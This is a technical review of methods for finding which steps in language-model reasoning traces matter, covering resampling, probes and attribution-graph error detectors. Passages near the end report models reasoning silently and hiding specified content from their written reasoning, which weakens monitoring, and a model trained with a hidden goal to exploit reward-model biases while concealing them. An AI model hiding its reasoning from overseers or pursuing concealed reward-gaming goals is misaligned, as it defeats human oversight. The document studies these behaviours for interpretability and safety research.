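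Some of the benefit of context may be spurious. The paper describes splitting the labelled steps, not the problems, into training and test sets, so steps from one trace could end up in both. The share of removable steps varies a lot between traces, so a probe could make better predictions by identifying which problem a step came from. Activations from a network with random weights also gave better-than-chance predictions. Testing on unseen problems would show how much this matters.

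Nikankin and colleagues also changed one step at a time and left the rest of the trace in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on the forced answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since later steps often contain the same information. Attention suppression has the same difficulty with a finished calculation, because the result stays in the text.

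A step labelled "important" therefore belongs to a small set of steps that is enough for the answer, but the answer might still have been the same without it. Deleting steps in sequence does help with overdetermination. If two steps each contain the same needed fact, the software can delete one but must then keep the other, whereas testing each deletion separately would find neither important. The order of deletion determines which one is kept.

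*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) comes closer to replacing resampling, because its probes predict resampling-based importance itself. It reports "reliable accuracy" with many orders of magnitude less compute. This reduction applies only once the probe is trained, and training it still requires resampling enough traces.

### The advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance with a quantity from reinforcement learning. Let Vₜ be the probability that a rollout starting just before step t ends in the same answer as the original trace. The advantage of step t is

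Aₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

The advantage is positive if the step made the original answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely. It can also be defined using the correct answer instead of the original one. KL divergence doesn't show whether a given answer became more or less likely, and it also includes shifts in probability between answers other than the one being studied.

Over a whole trace, the advantages add up to 1 − V₁, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. If the model had a 95% chance of giving its answer before it wrote anything, the steps together raise that chance by a net 5 percentage points. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put a misleading hint into questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with at least one step that clearly changed the odds was 58% without the hint and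 15% with it.

Advantage and counterfactual importance can disagree because they use different baselines. Suppose the model writes a step with a given meaning with probability q. Rollouts end in the original answer with probability v after such a step and w after a different one. Then

A = v − [q·v + (1 − q)·w] = (1 − q)(v − w)

Counterfactual importance compares v with w directly. Advantage multiplies their difference by 1 − q, the chance that the model would have written something else. With v = 90%, w = 10% and q = 0.8, the difference is 80 points but the advantage is only 16.

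Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model needs the value of each part and might well answer wrongly without one, but it works out the parts so reliably that each of these steps has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues regard this as correct, because we learn nothing new from such a step about where the model was heading. For someone choosing a token to trace, a high advantage suggests a branch point, where an attribution graph could show why the model took one branch. A step with low advantage may still be worth a graph to find out how the model calculated something it was always going to calculate.

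### Judged and measured importance

Two sentences in a reasoning trace can look much alike but differ in how much they change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one trace, a model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance doesn't change. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

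To test readers systematically, Du and colleagues took 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models and drew 50 rollouts from every step. The models ran without thinking mode, the setting that makes a model write out long reasoning. The text was split into steps at blank lines, so a step can be longer than a sentence. With 50 rollouts, the standard error of a step's estimated value can reach 7 points, so they fitted a curve that stays flat between sudden changes. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the value by more than 10 points with at least 95% probability. For Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps were consequential.

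They then asked language models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the steps, and fine-tuned others for the task. The main score was the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and label noise limits even a perfect ranking to roughly 0.5–0.65. The best model without fine-tuning reached only a ninth of this ceiling. Fine-tuned models scored 0.28–0.30 on responses with a wrong final answer and 0.065–0.10 on responses with a right one. In wrong responses, 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps that the fine-tuned models ranked highest were consequential, compared with 8–16% in right responses.

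Du and colleagues suspect that the wrong responses are partly just an easier case for recognising important steps, because the important step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

The judges may also have been too weak. Scores rose with size among the untrained judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Nikankin and colleagues used, is a 2025 model. But a model that is better at mathematics would not necessarily be a better judge. Advantage depends on what Qwen3-1.7B would otherwise have written, so the judge has to predict where that model tends to go wrong. For example, a small model may get a step right only half the time even if the step looks routine to an expert.

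These results also differ from the finding in *Thought Anchors* that calculations matter little. With thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential in Qwen3-1.7B's correct responses. The difference may arise because Qwen3-1.7B is a smaller model that makes more mistakes, or because a passage between two blank lines can contain both a plan and its calculation.

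### When the answer is settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ask when the rest of a trace stops mattering. They force the model to answer after each sentence and record its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence.

Every trace has a largest jump, so the claim depends on how sharp that jump is. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, which guarantees a large rise but not a sudden one. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the type of problem. Words such as "wait" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

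To check that the later text doesn't affect the answer, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when a fifth of the numbers after the boundary were changed, compared with 61% when a fifth of those before it were changed. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model still had an intact first part when the later text was altered, but had no intact text when the first part was altered. Changing half the numbers in the later text also changed the answer in 28% of cases, so the model was evidently still using that text.

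The larger problem is the reliance on forced answers. In the base-16 trace from *Thought Anchors*, the boundary would probably fall around sentence 41, where the model first writes 19. Resampling places the decisive change at sentence 13. The rollouts all gave the same answer only after sentence 73, so the doubts after sentence 41 could still lead to a different one. Cutting the trace at sentence 41 hides this because the model can't continue reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern only the answer the model gives when forced.

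They also trained probes to recognise from activations that the model has reached its final answer. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with training and test questions kept separate. The software stops after two positive predictions in a row:

| Model | Stops too early | Never stops | Stops exactly at the boundary | Median delay, as share of trace | Median tokens saved |
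|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |

(For gemma-4-26B, an appendix instead gives 5% too early and no misses.) The probes usually detect that the boundary has passed, but they rarely locate the sentence. That is enough to save compute. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first positive prediction kept 89% of its accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens, and stopping after five in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probes would be less useful for choosing a sentence to trace.

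The text up to a boundary is not hard to replace either. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* compared continuing from points within a trace with starting again on the same total token budget. A trace contained a point whose value a fresh start could not match in only 1 of 178 cases.

### From a probe to a mechanism

An accurate probe shows that a small classifier can extract information about a property from the model's activations. The model's later layers may still ignore that information, or the probe may rely on something that only correlates with importance. Nikankin and colleagues tested position, length, number of digits and several kinds of stock phrase, which together predicted importance much less accurately than the activations did.

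They conclude that activations contain more information about importance than tokens do. Strictly speaking, this can't be right, because the activations at a step are a function of the model's weights and the text so far. The experiment shows that the information is easier to extract after a capable model has processed the text. Their cross-model test supports this, since a probe trained on the activations of a different model that processed the trace predicted the labels just as well. So the probes may be detecting which steps are useful in the mathematics, more than anything specific to the model that wrote the trace.

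Probes could predict resampling scores even if the scores were artefacts of the measurement. For example, the similarity filter in counterfactual importance treats some kinds of wording differently from others, and a probe could predict the resulting artefact by learning to recognise that wording. The success of probes therefore doesn't show that the scores reflect real properties of the computation, although *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* argues that it does.

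Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* describes linear probes that predicted a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. On most tasks, they ranked a random positive case above a random negative one more than 90% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed over half of the answers. This is evidence that the direction affects the answer, although a strong enough push may change an answer even if the model barely uses that direction normally.

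Even a successful push does not show how the model computes the property or what it does with it. Nikankin and colleagues tried to interpret their probes by translating the weights into vocabulary tokens, but found nothing meaningful. An attribution graph might do better by showing which features on which earlier words make a step look important. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of activations, so it could replace a logit as the graph's target. Linear versions of the HARP probes were only 2 to 5 points less accurate than the nonlinear ones.

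### Reasoning that leaves no text

All of these methods assume that the important steps are written in the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, has found that models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

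AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in how well people can oversee AI systems. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

Researchers can still detect when a model doesn't need its written reasoning if they combine resampling with forced answers. Suppose 95% of rollouts from the start of a trace end in the same answer, so no step has much advantage. If the model gives that answer only 10% of the time when forced to answer immediately, it needs to write something, even though what it writes is predictable. If it gives that answer 95% of the time when forced, it probably doesn't need the written reasoning. Neither result shows how the model found the answer. Resampling can't score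 content that never appears in the trace, and a judge reading the trace can't assess it either.

The probe studies don't cover this case either. Nikankin and colleagues dropped problems the model could usually solve without reasoning, and Scalena and colleagues used a similar filter. As models improve, these filters will exclude more problems.

When a model answers straight from the prompt without writing out its reasoning, few sampled tokens obscure the causal link between question and answer, so an attribution graph can in principle trace the answer back to the question. But the graph then has to follow a long chain of internal steps, which is one of the failure cases Lindsey and colleagues listed.

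## Circuit-based Reasoning Verification: one attribution graph per reasoning step

Reading one attribution graph takes a person hours, so graphs for every step of a trace are of little use unless software can read them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to do this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released by Meta in October 2025. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph for each step, reduces it to a list of numbers, and uses the classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step is wrong. The researchers hypothesize that sound and flawed steps produce graphs with different "structural fingerprints".

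### From a graph to a list of numbers

The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of its 32 MLP layers, with 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 128 are active on any token. They then build a graph for each step with the *circuit-tracer* library, keeping at most 4,096 features, and prune it to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits. (They write that the transcoders replace the MLP layers outright, but their graphs contain error nodes, so these seem to be graphs of the usual local replacement model.)

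Each graph starts at the last token of a step and traces back from the logits of up to ten of the most likely next tokens. These tokens are candidates for what follows the step, such as a line break. For a step that ends in "7 * 14 = 98", the graph therefore explains what the model was about to write after "98", rather than why it wrote "98" or chose to multiply.

The classifier receives three groups of numbers:

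| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the likeliest next token, entropy of the output |
| Node statistics | Average influence, influence of the error nodes, size and spread of activations, number of remaining features in each layer |
| Shape of the graph | Edge weights, density, centrality, number of disconnected parts, shortest path from an input token to a logit |

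Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges, so a graph with 100 nodes and 495 edges has a density of 495/9,900 = 0.05. Betweenness centrality measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. A high maximum betweenness centrality in a graph means much of the influence passes through one node.

These numbers don't show what the features represent. Two graphs could have the same numbers even if one consisted mainly of addition features and the other mainly of multiplication features.

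The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. This choice matters little, since logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, ranked steps slightly better on two of the three sets of problems.

### Ranking errors and finding them

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K's school maths problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, software also prompted the 8B model to restate the expression after every step and checked whether its value had changed. They kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge alone. On about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the judge's labels matched the human consensus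 84.1% of the time, while agreement among the human annotators was 87.3%.

AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are really wrong, taken over all thresholds. The baselines measure the model's confidence in its output or look for patterns in its hidden states. All figures in the table are percentages:

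| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUPR, CRV | 0.97 | 28.92 | 14.3 |
| AUPR, best baseline | 0.38 | 5.59 | 10.80 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79.17 | 37.09 | 79.61 |

The AUPR figures are low mainly because errors are rare. A random ranking would get an AUPR roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so 0.97% on the Boolean problems is over four times chance, and 28.92% on arithmetic is about 24 times chance. The AUROC figures look much better because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the errors are.

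Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. A CRV threshold that catches 114 of them also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps contain an error. On the Boolean problems, catching the same share of errors means flagging about 7,900 correct steps to find 19 wrong ones.

The Boolean results are also uncertain. The test set has about 50 wrong steps, which gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 4 points. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reused the traces Zhao and colleagues released but left out the Boolean ones because they contained too few errors.

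### How much of the signal is structural

Removing the measures of graph shape lowered the classifier's AUROC on arithmetic from 92.47% to 90.89%, which suggests that shape helps it detect errors. Removing the global statistics instead lowered AUROC to 89.62%, and removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.31%. The shape measures thus contribute the least of the three groups, and much of what the classifier uses describes how many features are active and how strongly.

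The number of active features is a doubtful sign of a flawed computation. With up to 128 features per layer and 32 layers, each token adds as many as 4,096 active features, so the count mostly measures the length of the text so far. Zhao and colleagues present it as one of five highly predictive measures. Length may help predict errors because many traces open with a sentence such as "To evaluate this expression, we need to follow the order of operations", which can hardly be wrong.

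None of the baselines uses length or position. CRV still outperformed them when Zhao and colleagues compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators. This comparison controls for problem difficulty, but not for a step's position in the trace.

Cheung and colleagues tried surface cues on the arithmetic and GSM8K traces to decide how much of a trace one can keep before the first likely error. One of their scoring methods uses only features such as a step's length, punctuation and position, and it did well enough for them to conclude that the traces contain exploitable regularities. They could keep much longer stretches with a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade steps by reading them. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare CRV with a verifier of this kind, so their results don't show that graphs are the best way to find errors.

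Tracing from a different token also raises doubts about what the classifier detects. When Zhao and colleagues started each graph from the last token of the previous step, AUROC fell to 85.95% on arithmetic and 68.66% on Boolean problems but stayed the same on GSM8K. They call the advantage of the later position clear and consistent, although it did better in only five of nine comparisons. They suggest that a flawed computation is most visible once the step is complete. But 86% is high for a graph built before the model has written any of the step, so part of the signal is probably that some steps are harder than others.

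The transcoder features may be useful even without a graph. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier directly on transcoder activations from failed Qwen3 traces to distinguish problems the model could hardly ever solve from problems where a step partway through had ruined the attempt. Its AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 1) was higher than that of the best method that didn't use the model's internals, by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. The same classifier did worse on ordinary hidden states.

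### Transfer between kinds of problem

Zhao and colleagues also tested each classifier on problems of a kind it hadn't seen in training. These are the AUROC percentages:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
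| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

Among the tests of transfer between tasks, only training on arithmetic and testing on Boolean problems beat the best baseline, and two transfers did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns in the attribution graphs. That may be right, but a classifier that had partly learned the format of its training data would fail in the same way. For example, a feature count that marks a late step in a short arithmetic trace could mark an early step in a word problem. Training on all three datasets would help under either explanation, since the classifier could use the same numbers to identify the type of problem.

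### Correcting an error through one feature

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the classifier's signals point to causes by changing single features in two flawed solutions. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98" and finished with 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The measures the classifier weighted most heavily pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, and the researchers found feature 91814, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication, in the graph.

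They ran the model again up to the point of failure and held this feature at zero. The model now wrote "Add 7 to the result: 14 + 7 = 21" and then computed 7 * 21 = 147, the right answer.

A last-layer feature can act only by changing which token comes next. Holding it at zero presumably lowered the logit for "Multiply" enough that the model wrote "Add" instead, and the correct calculation followed from that word. The feature therefore affected the calculation through the text, and the experiment captures this effect because the model generated the rest of the solution anew.

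The experiment provides less evidence about the graph. CRV's usual graph starts from the logits at the end of the flawed step, after the model has written "98", and a last-layer feature can affect those logits only from that final position. The intervention had to act earlier, before the model wrote "Multiply". If the researchers found the feature in their usual graph, they showed that a multiplication feature favours the word "Multiply", not that the pattern in the graph caused the mistake. It is also unclear why the feature was active too early.

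The other error involved −(5 + (4 * 9)). The model reached 41 correctly, then wrote "Subtract 41 from −1" and got −42. When Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model switched operations here too, multiplying −1 by 41 to get −41.

The researchers call the study a proof of concept. A stronger test would take many wrong steps, change the features that the classifier flagged, and compare the results with those from changing equally active features that it did not flag.

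### Errors carried over from earlier steps

In the uncorrected solution, the last step, 98 + 7 = 105, is correct addition with a wrong number. A graph for this step would have "98" as an input and might look normal, with nothing linking 105 to the premature multiplication. Because CRV scores each step separately, it can't distinguish a new error from one carried over from an earlier step, unless the two happen to differ in the numbers computed from their graphs.

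Zhao and colleagues discard everything after the first wrong step in a trace, because the human annotators disagreed mostly about the steps that follow a mistake. This makes the labels cleaner, but the classifier is never trained or tested on steps that inherit an earlier error. Complete traces would contain such steps after every mistake that the model failed to correct.

Long reasoning traces make it harder even to tell which step is at fault, since a model that checks its work may correct a wrong step. Zhao and colleagues chose a model that doesn't search or backtrack because searching and backtracking can obscure what happens in a single step.

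Subhnil and colleagues studied long traces from Qwen3 in thinking mode and used resampling to define the failing step. They drew 8 or 16 rollouts from points along each failed trace. The failing step is the one after which at most 10% of rollouts reach the right answer, both from that point and from every later point tested. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat a rule that used only the trace's length in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule, but only under one of two training settings. A detector that used attribution graphs instead of probes would have to beat the same rule.

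Another obstacle is that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computing resources than methods based on outputs or hidden states, according to Zhao and colleagues, who offer it as a tool for research, not for routine checking. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, build a graph that takes much less computation, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. For each link, they calculate a "curvature" that compares its weight with those of the neighbouring links. Calculating it makes a forward pass take 18% longer. Using curvature improved four existing error detectors, one of them from 0.293 to 0.347 on a scale where 1 means finding the first error in every flawed solution and raising no false alarm on correct ones. But this graph contains no features, so there is nothing in it like the multiplication feature to test.

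### CodeCircuit: one graph per line of code

Other researchers have taken up the idea of reading errors from the shape of a graph. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses measures such as density and longest path to study answers based on retrieved documents. The closest successor to CRV is *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which builds one graph for each line of code that a model writes. The model is Gemma-2-2B-it, and the tasks are short programming exercises in Python, Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled the lines. The results are again AUROC percentages:

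| Language | Wrong lines | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Best result when trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 79.89 | 51.42 | 55.42 |
| Java | 38.3% | 68.06 | 57.52 | 62.15 |
| C++ | 33.2% | 72.21 | 59.07 | 59.33 |

He and colleagues didn't train any of the baselines on labelled code, which gives CodeCircuit an advantage. They describe the signs of error as universal across languages because transfer always beat one baseline, the probability of the most likely token, but this isn't the strongest baseline for Java or C++. For C++, the best transfer result is almost equal to the best baseline, and the classifier trained on Python scores below that baseline, at 57.10%.

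He and colleagues treat inherited errors in the opposite way to CRV. They instruct GPT-4o to count every line as wrong once an earlier line breaks the requirements of the task. Wrong lines therefore collect at the ends of programs, and a classifier could do well by estimating how much code comes before a line. This might also explain why AUROC rises from about 80% to nearly 92% as the Python programs grow from 10 to 30 lines, though He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activations.

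The programs are short because the software skips prompts longer than 550 characters. An 11-line binary search, one of the examples in *CodeCircuit*, takes up about 290 of those characters, not counting the task description.

In that example, the model wrote "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid - 1", a mistake that can make the search loop forever. He and colleagues traced the mistake to a middle-layer feature that they interpret as a preference for greedy matching. When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. If CodeCircuit traces from the end of each line, as CRV traces from the end of each step, its graph is better suited to this error than CRV's is to the premature multiplication. The flawed line ends at "mid", and the next-token prediction there determines whether the model ends the line or writes "- 1".

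## Joining token graphs and combining them with resampling

In the premature-multiplication example, a graph for the final "105" would lead back to the written "98" and stop there. The natural next step is to build a graph for "98", attach it to the first, and repeat until the joined graph reaches the problem. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that does this.

### Tracing back to the question

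The software starts from a token in the model's answer, builds an attribution graph for it and lists the earlier tokens that contribute to it. If the model wrote any of these tokens, the software builds a graph for each one, and repeats this until only tokens from the question are left. It then merges the graphs into one.

The merged graph contains a link that a single graph lacks, from the logits at one position to the token sampled there. This link relies on the assumption that, because the model wrote the token, everything that raised its logit should get credit for what followed. CAGE and similar methods rely on the same assumption when they pass token scores back through a trace.

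In an example from Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answers a problem with 14. Tracing back from the answer leads to numbers that entered the text in different ways. Some continue a sequence (1, 2, 3, 4), while the model copied others (30 and 28) from the question. The "1" of "14" depends on the equals sign before it, which explains why the model wrote a digit there but not why it wrote a 1.

The merged graph has tokens as its nodes, so it loses the features and any explanation they might offer. It also drops the weights, so a comma that contributes 1% of a token's input looks the same as a number that contributes 50%, if both survive pruning. The software then traces the comma back as well as the number.

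To test the method, Dai and colleagues kept only the tokens it identified as contributing and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The model did so more often with these tokens than with tokens chosen at random or by attention. However, the attention method used only the last layer and added up the attention each input token received directly from the response. The advantage could therefore come from the graphs or simply from following several links in a row.

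They also merged the graphs from many problems, making each node a pair of a token and a layer, and ranked the nodes by importance. Zeroing the model's activations at one of these nodes and letting it answer again also tests the node's effect through the text the model generates. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B had counted scissors as crayons and answered 19. With the full-stop node at layer 25 set to zero, it left out the scissors and correctly answered 17.

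Zeroing a top-ten node changed Qwen3-0.6B's answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the next ten nodes. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 28% and 25%. These interventions are severe because the top nodes belong to tokens that occur throughout a text, such as spaces and "the". Zeroing "the" at layer 27 made the model repeat one phrase endlessly. Zeroing equally common tokens that rank low would be a useful comparison.

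Each problem took between half an hour and three hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip, and texts were limited to 200 to 900 tokens. If a 900-token text took three hours, a trace of 4,208 tokens would take about 14 hours at the same rate. It would probably take longer, because each graph grows with the text before it.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, by some of the same researchers, also uses graphs of tokens and layers. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, and influence was less concentrated on a single node. The researchers may be right that this reflects better use of the evidence, but answers with more written reasoning could also have longer paths.

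### Comparing graphs with the written reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a method for detecting unfaithful chains of thought, meaning those that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. To save work, it traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained for CRV.

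The software first discards the tokens in each sentence about which the model had the least uncertainty. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It then scores the token as

importance = necessity × (1 + β · uncertainty)

where necessity combines the two measured changes, β is usually 0.5, and the software rescales both necessity and uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. A token with a necessity of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 would score 1.0. The software keeps the highest-scoring tokens and builds a graph from the last of them, with only features at the selected tokens as sources.

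A neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector, and averaging the model's hidden states at layer 15 gives a second vector for the same sentence. The software then builds a graph of the whole trace from each set of vectors, with sentences as nodes, and measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

In both graphs, the software links each sentence to the next one and also links sentences with similar vectors. These links do not come from tracing. Each attribution graph covers only selected tokens in its own sentence, so the method does not show whether, for example, sentence 8 depended on sentence 3.

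It is also unclear to what extent the distance compares the text with the computation. Both vectors come from the model's activations. Shen and colleagues train the network to make the distance small for traces that people labelled faithful and large for the others, so the distance is the output of a trained classifier. The labellers judged visible signs in the text, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and could not see what the model computed.

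The test data come from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of labelled traces on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The 11 baselines include five ways of altering the trace or the question, a language model acting as a judge, and CRV. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. All figures are percentages:

| Questions | Accuracy, CIE-Scorer | Accuracy, best baseline | F1, CIE-Scorer | F1, best baseline |
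|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

(The paper's text puts the gain in accuracy on algebra at 5.4 points, but the table gives 3.3.)

The gains in F1 are small. Nearly all the baselines' accuracies on TruthfulQA are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of about 90 traces and a standard error of 4 to 5 points for each accuracy. CIE-Scorer also learns from labelled traces, which most of the baselines don't do.

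The saving in computation is clearer. CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV and needed about half the memory. CRV ran out of memory on the logic and biomedical questions, even on a chip with 80 GB. CIE-Scorer chooses which tokens to trace by replacing tokens and regenerating the sentence, which is a small form of resampling. It stops at the end of the sentence, so it can't show whether a token changed the answer.

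### A hidden goal and fifty continuations

Anthropic researchers had already combined an attribution graph with resampling to the end of a response. They studied a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The colleagues first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's responses during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. One supposed bias is towards responses that tell people to vote when politics comes up. Another, which the model was never trained to exploit, is towards responses that advise calling 9-1-1 when the subject is law.

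When a user asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then, in a new paragraph, urged the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. The researchers sampled 50 continuations starting at the line break before that paragraph. Of these, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting.

The researchers built a graph for the first word after the line break, where the topic changes. It contained features for reward-model biases, which received most of their input from features for dialogue between a human and an AI assistant. One of these bias features was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, but in only one of them when the researchers removed the dialogue format. In the law-school graph, the bias features combined with features for law to promote features for emergencies and voting, as well as openings such as "Remember" and "By the way".

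The researchers then inhibited the bias features and drew 50 new continuations. Mentions of 9-1-1 fell to 6% and encouragement to vote fell to 0%. The sampling error for each figure is at most 7 percentage points, so the change is far too large to be noise.

The experiment follows an internal cause through text that the model had not yet written, which the graph alone can't do. The features explain why the model added irrelevant advice, but not why a particular response mentioned 9-1-1 instead of voting. Nearly every continuation mentioned one or the other, and both kinds can start with the same words, so explaining the choice would require a graph at the point where they diverge.

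### Steering groups of neurons

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They built graphs for about 150 variants of the prompt, each starting from the last token before the reply, and sorted the important neurons into 20 groups. They then switched groups off or doubled their activations on the original prompt, and sampled 50 replies each time. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

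Without any change, 28% of replies were harmful. The table shows the five groups for which Arora and colleagues give detailed results. The correlation is between a group's influence in the graphs and the rate of harmful replies across the prompt variants:

| Group | Correlation | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| C9 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
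| C16 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| C8 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| C1 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

A group with a negative correlation should suppress harmful replies, so switching it off should make them more common. That happened with C3, but switching off C16 or C8 eliminated harmful replies. Switching off C1 made them more common, even though its correlation is positive. The correlations correctly predicted both results only for C3 and C9, the two groups with the strongest correlations. Arora and colleagues think C16 has more to do with following instructions in general. C16 shows why it is worth checking a plausible graph by sampling complete replies.

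### A procedure for long traces

These experiments suggest a general way to connect an internal feature to the answer at the end of a long trace:

1. Resample from each sentence to find a branch point.
2. Within that sentence, find the first token where continuations that lead to different answers part.
3. Build a graph for the difference between the logits of the competing tokens.
4. Inhibit the features that contribute most to this difference.
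5. Resample to the end of the trace, and compare the change in the answers with the change predicted from the earlier steps.

No study from 2026 appears to carry out all five steps. The hidden-goal experiment comes closest. It used resampling, a graph, inhibition and more resampling, but the researchers chose a point where the change of topic was obvious and did not predict the size of the effect. Arora and colleagues started from the beginning of the reply and traced the sum of the five highest logits. Step 2 has a precedent in *Forking Paths*, where Bigelow and colleagues sampled completions after each likely token.

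Tracing a difference between logits is simple because the local replacement model is linear. The edge from a feature to the difference is its edge to the first logit minus its edge to the second. A feature that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to the second therefore has an edge of 2 to the difference. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by e², or about 7.4.

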